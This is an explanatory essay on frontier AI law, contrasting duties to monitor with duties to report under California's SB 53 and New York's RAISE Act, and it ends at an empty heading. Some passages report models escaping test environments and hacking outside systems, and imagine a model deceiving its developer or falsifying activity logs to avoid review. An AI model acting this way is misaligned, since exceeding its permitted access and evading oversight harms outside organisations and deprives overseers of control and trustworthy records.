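# Duties to monitor and duties to report in frontier AI law

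## What is the difference between a duty to monitor and a duty to report?

A duty to report requires a company to notify a public authority of a harmful event. A duty to monitor requires the company to look for such events, whether or not it has heard of any. A law can impose either duty without the other. The European Union's AI Act imposes both on the providers of high-risk AI systems. According to *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026), they must report serious incidents and carry out "post-market monitoring", which means gathering evidence about a system after its release.

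American states have so far concentrated on reporting. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most capable AI models to report certain serious events to the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will impose a similar duty from 1 January 2027. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, counts an Illinois law as the third of this kind. Neither the California nor the New York law expressly requires developers to search for misuse of their models.

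SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the unofficial copy of the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A foundation model is a general-purpose model that learns from a broad body of data and can be adapted to many tasks. A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

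Legislators want reports from these companies because they know little without them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, describes a dilemma in which governments may entrench rules that do not work if they regulate early, and may leave the public exposed if they wait. It presents SB 53 as a way to produce evidence in the meantime. Because the companies hold much of the expertise, they design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, which public bodies then check. Incident reports are part of that evidence, and they can contain only what the companies have found out.

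### Misuse after release

Misuse is harmful use of a model by a person. The fullest public reports of it come from developers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* lists the seven areas: hacking, fraud, surveillance, influence operations (covert campaigns to sway opinion), work on conventional weapons, misuse in biology, and illicit distillation, which is the unauthorised use of one model's answers to train another. WDBO reported nine influence operations, from Russia, Iran, Turkey and elsewhere, in which groups created hundreds of social media accounts that seemed to belong to ordinary people and used them to push a single political view. A separate Anthropic analysis drew on 832 accounts that the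 company banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity.

These are the company's own figures, and they include only the misuse it detected. The Next Web also reported that, apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models, which are among its most powerful. A list of detected cases cannot show whether there was no other misuse of those models or Anthropic missed it.

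SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to report critical safety incidents, a category defined mostly by death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. Fraud and fake accounts do not by themselves qualify. But a developer would use much the same monitoring tools to find a fraud ring as to find a group planning a mass poisoning, so these smaller cases are the best available evidence of what the tools can do.

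Suppose a fraud ring uses a model to write messages to pensioners. The victims see the messages, the banks see the transfers and the police see the complaints, but none of them sees the ring's requests or the model's answers. A developer that runs the model on its own servers sees both, and can connect requests from one account over several weeks. This is why *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), on which SB 53 draws, recommended a reporting system to narrow the gap between what industry knows and what government knows.

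Developers still have a limited view. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that signs of an incident are often scattered among cloud providers, partner companies and the makers of applications built on the model, so no single party sees them all. A developer may also see little or nothing of how customers use a model if it has agreed not to keep their data, or of how people use models they run on their own machines.

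### What monitoring consists of

Sidhu and colleagues define incident monitoring as systematically collecting data so that an organisation can detect an incident and understand its causes. They describe detection as a series of layers. Automated classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as "harmless" and "possible weapons request", screen what users type and what the model answers during the conversation. Slower classifiers that use more computing power then re-examine the exchanges that the fast ones flagged. The organisation also periodically reviews logs in bulk to look for patterns that no single conversation reveals.

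Human reviewers then separate false alarms from real incidents, judge how serious each incident is and pass it to whoever must act. This review is expensive, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that the burden grows with the number of alerts. The developer therefore has to choose how sensitive its classifiers should be. If it raises the threshold for an alert, it has fewer accounts to review and fewer chances to learn of an incident.

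Review depends on retained logs. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that a developer record its retention policy and, for each concern, when it noticed the problem, who assessed it, what evidence they consulted and what they decided. Without such records, an investigator who hears of an attack in June cannot establish what the attacker asked the model in April. LaRoche objects that the state laws require a report without specifying the investigation that should follow or the evidence a developer must keep. Retention also creates a privacy risk because the logs contain users' private conversations, and Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive details from supposedly anonymized data.

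Lastly, developers learn of problems through tips from outsiders such as users, security researchers, journalists and the police. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. The study covered production incidents, which are mostly service faults, so the figure is not a rate for misuse. But it shows that automated monitoring leaves gaps even where a company has strong commercial reasons to close them. Some harms are also spread so thinly over so many people that a developer will hear of them only if someone complains.

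Sidhu and colleagues compared the published safety frameworks of eleven developers. Six explicitly described monitoring model outputs (Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Microsoft, NVIDIA and xAI), while the other five, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, made only ambiguous or general commitments. Seven described monitoring users. Anthropic was not one of the seven, although it banned those 832 accounts. A published framework is therefore a poor guide to what a company does, but outsiders have little other evidence of whether a developer monitors.

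### Misuse and the conduct of the model itself

Some incidents involve no ill-intentioned user. In a containment incident, a model being tested or used internally acts on outside systems without authorisation. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* describes two disclosures from the summer of 2026. OpenAI admitted that one of its models had left a controlled test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken out of their test environments and entered the systems of three outside organisations.

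SB 53 has a single reporting duty for both kinds of event, and its findings refer to catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions". However, many events do not qualify. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the OpenAI hack fell outside the law. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026), Newsom's executive order of 18 September 2026 asked for recommendations on adding such loss-of-control incidents to the definition of a reportable event.

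The line between misuse and a containment incident is not always sharp. WDEZ reported Anthropic's finding that in many cyberattacks, humans supervised while AI systems did much of the work. The distinction still matters for monitoring because the developer has to look in different places. It finds misuse by examining customers' accounts after release, and containment incidents by watching its own training runs and test environments, often before any customer has used the model. The definition that Sidhu and colleagues use covers only the period after release, so a duty written in those terms would not have covered the Hugging Face attack. The amendment to SB 53 that OpenAI proposed in August 2026 would require monitoring of models in training or evaluation, which would not detect customers misusing a released model.

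### When a duty to report begins

Every reporting duty needs a trigger, the moment when the developer's time to report starts. In an invented case, an attacker releases a toxin on 1 March that was made with expert-level help from a model, and it seriously injures sixty people. A classifier had flagged the attacker's account in February, but nobody at the developer had opened the alert. The time to report would start as follows, from the narrowest trigger to the widest.

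- A formal determination: on 20 March the developer's safety committee records its conclusion that a reportable incident has occurred.
- Actual knowledge: on 9 March an investigator at the company reads the attacker's conversations and recognises the attack in them.
- Facts that support a reasonable belief: on 5 March the police give the company the attacker's name, and staff match it to an account with an alert about the same toxin.
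- Constructive knowledge, which is knowledge the law attributes to someone because a reasonable inquiry would have produced it: on 2 March the attack is in every newspaper, and a careful company would have searched its alerts for the toxin that day.

If the law allowed 72 hours, the report would be due on 5 March under constructive knowledge and on 23 March under a formal determination. Real statutes can combine triggers. The RAISE Act's 72 hours run from either a determination or the developer's "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" (New York State Senate, *Section 1422*, 2026). SB 53 allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident but does not define the word.

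The trigger for a duty to report determines who bears the risk of delay. If the trigger is the developer's own determination, the developer can delay reporting by putting off that decision. An actual knowledge trigger prevents this, but the regulator must prove what somebody at the company knew. Under a reasonable belief trigger, the developer is not excused if its staff failed to draw the obvious conclusion from the facts they had, but the facts must still have reached them. The clock would not have started on 5 March if the police had never called.

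Only constructive knowledge covers facts that nobody at the company learned, and its scope depends on how much inquiry counts as reasonable. If no statute and no settled industry practice calls for a search of old alerts after an attack, the developer can argue that a reasonable company would have found nothing either. (Deliberately avoiding the facts is a different matter, which courts may treat as knowledge under the doctrine of wilful blindness.)

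### Monitoring as a separate obligation

A duty to monitor applies before any of these reporting deadlines starts to run. A developer can breach it by failing to monitor, even in a year when no incident occurs. A developer that monitors carefully and finds nothing has complied and has nothing to report.

Legislators can combine a duty to monitor with any of the four reporting triggers. Suppose the law in the invented case had also required the developer to review flagged accounts within a day. If the trigger were a formal determination, the company would have read the conversations in February and might have prevented the attack, but a report after an attack would still have waited for the committee. If the trigger were actual knowledge, an investigator who had already read the conversations would have recognised the attack from the first news of it, and the reporting period would have started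 on about 2 March. If it were reasonable belief, staff would have had the decisive facts without a call from the police. If it were constructive knowledge, the review rule would determine what a reasonable inquiry includes, so the developer could no longer argue that a careful company would have left the alert unopened.

A shorter reporting deadline is no substitute for a duty to monitor. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), Newsom's panel of experts recommended in November 2026 that California cut its 15-day reporting deadline to 48 hours. That would make developers report incidents sooner after discovering them, but it would not make them discover incidents sooner.

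The word "monitoring" causes some confusion because it has a second meaning in this debate. In its findings for SB 53, the California legislature declared that incident reporting allows the government to monitor the effects of AI after release. Here the state does the monitoring, by reading what developers send. If a developer has not looked for incidents, the state has nothing from that developer to read and depends on a member of the public or an employee coming forward.

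Developers may well monitor without a legal duty to do so. Anthropic evidently does, and companies have their own reasons to keep criminals off their services. But developers can reduce their monitoring, and they hold most of the information that would reveal a reduction. It is therefore unclear whether a law can rely on reports if it does not require anyone to monitor.

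## What must developers report in California, New York and Illinois, and when?

New York's legislature took its list of reportable events almost word for word from California's, so the California text settles most of what developers must report in both states. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) became law on 29 September 2025. It requires every frontier developer to report any "critical safety incident" involving its frontier models. An event qualifies if it is one of four kinds:

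- Weight theft: someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its answers), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- Catastrophic harm: harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- Loss of control: a loss of control of the model causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception: the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

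Only deception can qualify as a reportable incident without actual harm. Weight theft and loss of control qualify once a single person suffers bodily injury. The threshold for catastrophic harm is much higher, because a catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. On the most natural reading, such a risk has not materialised until harm on that scale has occurred. A regulator could argue that an attack that injured twenty people and could have killed hundreds also qualifies, because the statute does not say how much harm must result and instructs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. A developer could argue that the definition covers only "foreseeable" risks and so excludes a harm nobody foresaw.

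The legislature excluded evaluations only from the deception category. A developer need not report deception that occurs in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", such as a test in which researchers give a model a reason to lie about its actions and watch whether it does. If a model under test escaped its test environment and disabled a hospital ventilator, killing the patient, the developer would have to report a loss of control even though the death happened during a test. The exclusion also does not cover deception in tests with some other purpose. For example, a model might falsify its own activity logs to avoid review during a test of how well it writes software. That test was not designed to elicit deception, so the developer must report the event if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The statute provides no measure of "materially increased", and the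 developer is the first to judge it.

### When misuse qualifies

A customer's misuse of a model can qualify only as catastrophic harm, because weight theft concerns intruders and the other two kinds concern the model's own conduct. The scale of the harm is not the only hurdle. The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
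- acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack or would, if a human did it, be murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition therefore covers deliberate misuse in two main cases: when someone gets a model's help with a weapon of mass destruction, and when someone has a model carry out a crime without meaningful supervision. A cyberattack that a gang directs step by step is outside the definition, however much damage it does. Anthropic found that humans supervised many of the attacks in which AI systems did much of the work. Whether a developer had to report a billion-dollar attack of that type would depend on whether the supervision was "meaningful". The developer would have to judge this from the instructions the attackers typed, which may be only part of what they did.

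The legislature also excluded risks from lawful federal government activity, from information available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, and from the model's combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Lost share value does not count towards the $1 billion, although "property" includes intangible property.

The definition of a critical safety incident does not cover attempts either. If a developer notices that a customer is getting expert help with a nerve agent, closes the account and calls the police, who arrest the customer before any release, nobody has been harmed. Under the text, no critical safety incident has occurred and the developer owes OES no report. Developers may therefore keep to themselves the plots they catch in time, even though the state could learn most from these about how well monitoring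 works.

### How the definition narrowed in 2025

Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have produced more reports of this sort. The bill grew out of Governor Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, a stricter bill. After the veto, he convened the working group whose report recommended transparency and incident reporting. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes the bill as it then stood and the changes that its author, Senator Scott Wiener, had agreed to make. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), was for a hearing on 11 September and covers the text as Wiener amended it on 5 September.

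| Kind of incident | Bill as amended 8 July | With the changes agreed by 16 July | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | Any unauthorised access, modification or copying | No change | Only if death or bodily injury results |
| Catastrophic harm | Threshold of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | Same threshold, but from a single incident and a narrower list of model conduct |
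| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | Any, outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | No change | Only if it also demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| First crossing of a danger threshold that the developer has set | Not reportable | Reportable | Not reportable |

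Under the July drafts, a developer would have had to report the theft of a model's weights within 15 days of discovering it, even if the thieves had not yet used them. The enacted text requires a report only once someone has died or been injured as a result. For two months, the bill would also have treated a model's first crossing of a capability threshold as an incident in itself, but the enacted text does not. Developers set these thresholds in their own safety documents to mark when a model needs stronger safeguards, for example because of how much it could help with biological weapons.

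The wording on misuse also changed. In July, a model's "dangerous capability" included the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", or to commit other crimes with "limited human intervention". The September text replaced both with conduct that has no meaningful human oversight. The July drafts also counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", whereas the enacted text counts only harm from a single incident. A year-long fraud campaign that took $1 billion from many thousands of victims could have been one scheme, but it is much harder to describe as one incident.

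Some changes broadened the reporting duty. The threshold for catastrophic harm fell from 100 people to 50, and the duty now applies to every frontier developer, not only to large ones as in the July text. But the committee's September analysis describes the changes overall as a narrowing in response to opponents' concerns, and notes that certain categories now cover only incidents that result in harm. The same analysis describes the reporting system as a way to deal with potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes". Of the four kinds of incident in the enacted definition, only deception is likely to give the state a warning before anyone is harmed.

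The act's whistleblower chapter still uses a slightly wider definition. There, theft of model weights counts if it causes property damage, and the definition also covers foundation models below the computing threshold. The chapter uses this definition only to identify the employees it protects, those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents, so it does not expand what the company must report.

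### Fifteen days, or twenty-four hours

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of "discovering" it. The synopsis in the committee's September analysis measures the period from the incident, but the statute and the committee's fuller explanation measure it from discovery. The statute does not define "discovering," and how a court might read the word matters a good deal for a developer that has avoided finding out about an incident.

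Even for a developer that looks for incidents, the reporting period starts only when it discovers a *critical safety incident*, which means both the event and the facts that make it qualify. If a company learns on Monday that its model helped to make a toxin that has injured thirty people, and the number passes fifty on Thursday, the period probably starts on Thursday at the earliest. Hospitals and police would hold those figures, so the start of the period could depend on how closely the company followed the news of an attack it already knew its model was involved in.

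A developer that discovers that an incident could imminently kill or seriously injure someone must notify an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. Wiener agreed to this rule in July after the committee asked whether the Attorney General, who was then to receive the reports, could respond quickly enough to an immediate threat. According to both committee analyses, a developer that has alerted the police still has 15 days to file the ordinary report. An earlier version required disclosure "as soon as practicable" and within 24 hours, but the enacted version keeps only the 24-hour limit.

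The committee's own example of a case for the 24-hour rule is a developer that detects that its model has helped to develop a bioweapon. Oddly, the enacted text may not cover that case. The rule applies to a "critical safety incident" that poses an imminent risk, and a bioweapon that has not yet hurt anyone is not obviously such an incident. The committee evidently expected developers to warn the police, and a court might agree if it took seriously the instruction to construe the act liberally. But a company that wanted to stay silent would have the stronger literal argument. Companies may still warn the police voluntarily, and most would have strong reasons to.

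Three industry groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, objected to the deadline for a different reason. They told the committee that a developer may not know all the facts within 15 days of discovery, and asked for flexibility while an investigation continued. The statute addresses this by requiring little in the first report and allowing a developer that learns more to file an amended one, but it does not require the amendment. A developer could therefore file a report with few details on the fifteenth day, complete its investigation a month later and send OES none of the results.

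The groups also asked the legislature to clarify that developers have no duties for models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified. The enacted act has no such exception. A company that publishes its model weights might still have to report harm caused by an altered copy on someone else's computer, if it discovers the harm and the copy still counts as one of "its" frontier models. It would seldom learn of such harm except from the press or the police.

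### What the state receives

The reporting mechanism must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. The statute does not list the date the developer discovered the incident, so unless OES asks for it, OES cannot tell from the form whether the developer met its 15-day deadline. The statute also does not list how the developer found out, which would show whether its own monitoring detected the incident or an outsider reported it.

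The public can report incidents through the same mechanism. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page of the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center, links to a portal that takes reports from developers and the public, along with the periodic summaries of risk from internal use that large developers must submit. OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. This discretion matters most when a developer has missed an incident, since a report from a victim or a researcher would then be the only one the state had.

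Incident reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists and rival companies cannot obtain them by request. The legislature found that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. OES and the Attorney General may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security.

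From 1 January 2027, OES must also produce an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. This report will be the public's main view of the system, but it may reveal little. Because the law covers only a handful of companies, OES will have trouble describing a single incident without identifying the company that reported it. The statute also forbids OES to include anything that would compromise trade secrets or a developer's cybersecurity. A year with no reported incidents will be hard to interpret, because it might mean that nothing happened or that incidents went undetected.

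California's OES may also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are equivalent to or stricter than the state's. A developer can then comply with the federal standard instead if it declares its intention to do so. The federal standard need not require any report to California, so OES could receive fewer reports as a result. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract or where federal law preempts it.

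### Who can be fined

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Frontier developers that earn too little to count as large must also report critical safety incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine for them if they fail to. A heavily funded laboratory with a powerful model and few customers could be in that position.

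The $1 million cap is a tenth of the highest figure in the July amendments. Those amendments had also tied the amount to what the company knew:

| Violation under the July amendments | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Unknowing, with no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe | $10,000, after a 30-day chance to correct it |
| Knowing without such a risk, or unknowing with one | $100,000 |
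| Knowing, with such a risk | $1 million, then $10 million for later violations |

The enacted text drops the earlier penalty tiers. In a dangerous case, those tiers would have set the maximum penalty for a company that did not realise it was breaking the law at a tenth of the maximum for one that did, or a hundredth for a repeat violation. The maximum no longer depends on whether the company knew, although a court might still treat a deliberate failure to report as more severe. The enacted text also drops the chance to correct minor violations, and the legislature did not grant the 60-day correction period that industry groups had requested.

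For the companies that can be fined, one million dollars is a small sum. It is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that qualifies as large, and a far smaller share for the biggest. The statute does not specify whether each day of delay is a separate violation. The fine may matter less to a company than the lawsuit and the publicity, which would follow only if the Attorney General learned of the incident some other way.

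### New York

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had finished with SB 53, and the two bills then differed considerably. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes a bill that would have required developers to report safety incidents to the state Attorney General within 72 hours, much as companies report data breaches. It would also have barred them from releasing a model they judged would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. According to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*, reportable incidents could have included breaches by outside attackers and alarming behaviour by models, and penalties ran up to $30 million.

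Governor Kathy Hochul wanted something closer to California's law. When she signed the bill in December 2025, she objected in a memorandum that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and announced an agreement with the legislature to change it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). In New York, a governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will soon amend it through a follow-up law, called a chapter amendment. The December text was therefore provisional in most respects, but the negotiations that produced the agreement settled the reporting rule.

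City & State New York (2025) reported that Hochul had proposed California's terms, which were a 15-day deadline and a duty to report only when an incident had definitely taken place. Legislative leaders rejected those terms and won back the 72-hour deadline and a duty to report when a developer reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* lists both as protections that go beyond California's. Press accounts of the signing sometimes left out the reasonable-belief trigger. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), for example, described a 72-hour period that starts when a company determines that an incident has occurred.

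The chapter amendment, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in January, replaces the December article. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new article does not ban the release of dangerous models. It adopts California's definitions of catastrophic risk and of the four kinds of critical safety incident, including the evaluation exclusion for deception. Developers must now report an outside attacker's breach, one of eWeek's examples, only if it leads to death, injury or catastrophic harm. A supervised cyberattack and a foiled weapons plot are therefore outside both SB 53 and the New York law.

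New York differs in what triggers the duty to report. A frontier developer must report within 72 hours of a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred, or within 72 hours of learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has. Since the two periods are joined by "or", a developer might claim that it complied by reporting within 72 hours of its own determination, however late it made one. A court would probably hold the developer to whichever deadline came first, because the developer's reading would make the reasonable-belief trigger redundant, and legislators had insisted on that trigger.

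New York's reporting deadline can fall well before California's. Suppose that on 3 May the police give a developer strong evidence of a qualifying attack, and on 10 May the developer formally concludes that its model was involved. The New York report is due on 6 May. The California report is due on 18 May if the developer "discovered" the incident when it received the evidence, and on 25 May if discovery means the formal conclusion. A developer that operates in both states will have to prepare for the New York date and would gain little by withholding the same facts from OES.

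New York's wider trigger does not apply to its 24-hour rule for emergencies, which copies California's. That rule applies when a developer "discovers" that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. A company with good grounds to believe that an attack is under way, but no confirmation, therefore has 72 hours to report.

Reports go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. They must cover the same four items as in California and are exempt from New York's public records law. The office may pass reports to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General, who brings the lawsuits. The office must publish anonymised summaries from 1 January 2028, a year later than OES. If it accepts a federal reporting standard as equivalent, developers that follow that standard must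 send the state copies of their federal reports at the same time, which California does not require.

New York's office can also develop the rules further. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the rulemaking authority of the office's department as broad, so the office may be able to spell out, for example, what facts are sufficient for a reasonable belief. In California, OES can write regulations under the incident-reporting section only to designate federal standards. SB 53 also requires the state's Department of Technology to review definitions annually, but that review covers "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", not "critical safety incident". New York's office must include any updates it recommends to the law in its annual report, and these are not limited to particular definitions.

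New York lowered its penalties to nearly California's level. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the Senate bill for the chapter amendment, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, down from the $10 million and $30 million that the committee in California had cited for the earlier bill. As in California, all frontier developers must report, but only large ones face these fines. The amendment also defines large developers by revenue instead of computing power, which leaves fewer companies with the heavier obligations, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Private individuals cannot sue under the act.

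New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts accredited universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. Neither limit is likely to exclude a major commercial developer, since its models will have users in New York.

### Illinois, and the laws side by side

The Illinois law, Senate Bill 315, dates from July 2026. New York copied California's definition of an incident but chose a different trigger, deadline, recipient and penalty, so developers cannot infer the Illinois terms from the other two laws. The table covers only California and New York.

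| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Weight theft or loss of control that causes death or bodily injury; catastrophic harm; deception of the developer that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | The same |
| Who must report | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Trigger | "Discovering" the incident | A determination that an incident has occurred, or learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has |
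| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours from discovery, to an appropriate authority such as the police | The same |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can be fined for not reporting | Large frontier developers only | Large frontier developers only |
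| Annual public summary | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |

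## Do these state laws require looking in any other way?

SB 53 requires some developers to look for incidents, but only as far as they have promised to. As enacted, it requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, which explains how the developer manages catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects. One is "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". Another is assessing and managing catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its own models, including the risk that a model gets around the mechanisms meant to oversee it.

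### How a promise becomes a duty

The legislature let developers decide what these descriptions contain and did not require classifiers, log reviews or any other kind of search. But a developer must follow the framework it has published, and failing to do so is one of the four grounds on which the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty.

Suppose a company's framework promises that classifiers will screen every conversation for requests about biological weapons and that a person will open each alert within a day. If the company lets alerts pile up for three weeks, it has broken its framework, even if every alert was a false alarm and nobody was hurt. If another company's framework says only that it may learn of incidents from its own systems, staff, users or the press, the Attorney General would struggle to find a sentence it had broken, even if it ran no classifiers at all. The second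 company monitors less but is in the safer legal position, which gives company lawyers a reason to keep the wording vague.

The act may still set a minimum for detection. It defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so the Attorney General could argue that a document with no protocol for finding incidents is not a framework. Failing to publish a compliant document is itself a violation. A developer would reply that the statute only requires it to describe how it "approaches" identifying incidents, and that waiting for the police or the public to call is an approach. The legislature's findings favor the developer's reading. They describe the act's aim as more transparency and add that safety "will depend in part on" developers taking due care, which suggests that legislators knew the act did not prescribe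 that care. A court might reject a framework that did not address detection, but it would have little basis for requiring good detection.

The requirement is also limited to critical safety incidents. A developer must describe how it identifies them, but it can comply without promising to look for fraud or failed weapons plots. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold do not need a framework, so the requirement does not apply to them.

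Unlike the reporting rules, the framework duty does not depend on an incident. OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face was not reportable, as Pho reported, but OpenAI would still have violated that duty if it had promised a safeguard in its framework and failed to operate it.

### Withdrawing a promise

A developer must review its framework at least once a year and can change it at any time without approval. If a change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act sets no standard for the justification, so a developer could apparently drop daily review of alerts on the ground that it cost too much.

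It is unclear which version binds a developer between adopting a new framework and publishing it. Suppose a company adopts a framework on 1 June that drops its daily review, stops the reviews that day and posts the new version on 30 June. Until then, the public would be reading a promise that the company no longer kept. The company could argue that it was following its modified framework and had published it within the 30 days allowed. The Attorney General could argue that the act binds a developer to its published framework, so the company had to continue the reviews until 30 June. Both readings fit the text. On either one, the company would be in breach if it had already stopped the reviews in May, because a revision does not excuse earlier conduct.

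The main drawback of withdrawing a promise is therefore publicity. A company that drops a monitoring commitment has to announce it and give a reason, and journalists, competitors and the Attorney General can all read the announcement. A company can avoid this publicity by never making the commitment.

### What the companies have promised

Developers were publishing safety policies before any law required them to. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Sidhu and colleagues found Anthropic and xAI more explicit about monitoring model outputs than OpenAI or Google DeepMind. If the same wording appears in the documents these companies use to comply with SB 53, Anthropic and xAI face more legal risk than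 the other two. But a company that says it monitors outputs, without saying how much of its traffic or how quickly, has committed only to some monitoring.

The document a company uses for SB 53 also need not be its best-known policy. In May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements, and designated it there as its framework under the California act. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said that its older *Preparedness Framework* includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. The older document includes some firm commitments, such as not to deploy models with "High" capabilities until OpenAI has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. On OpenAI's account, that commitment is outside SB 53. The Attorney General could dispute this, because the older document also consists of protocols for managing catastrophic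 risk and OpenAI writes that the two "together describe" its practices.

In the newer document, OpenAI is vaguest about exactly the kind of looking that would reveal misuse:

| What OpenAI wrote | What would breach it |
|---|---|
| Potential incidents "may be detected through various channels", including automated monitoring, staff, users, regulators and the press | Almost nothing |
| Its techniques include "post-launch monitoring tools (classifiers, automated detection, human review, and investigations)" | Running none of these tools, and perhaps abandoning one of them |
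| It triages and investigates potential incidents "as appropriate", following an internal response plan | Ignoring a serious alert for no good reason |
| It protects the weights of unreleased models with measures that include "continuous monitoring" | Any real gap in that monitoring |
| It publishes material changes to the framework, with justifications, within 30 days | Missing the date |

OpenAI's firmest monitoring promise protects its own property. Its promise about customers amounts to saying that it has monitoring tools and uses them. The lack of detail is most striking for influence operations. OpenAI writes that monitoring after release may be the best safeguard against these, better than tests before release, but does not commit to any amount of it.

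The internal response plan could matter more than the published text. OpenAI promises to handle potential incidents according to this plan, so the Attorney General could obtain a copy and argue that breaking the plan breaks the framework. But OpenAI can rewrite the plan without telling anyone, since the act requires it to publish changes only to the framework. It is also unclear when the plan applies. OpenAI's procedures begin once a potential incident "is identified", and in the invented toxin case nobody opened the February alert. A company with this wording would have had to assess the account if a classifier's alert counts as identification, but would have broken nothing if a person must read the alert first.

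### The allegations against OpenAI

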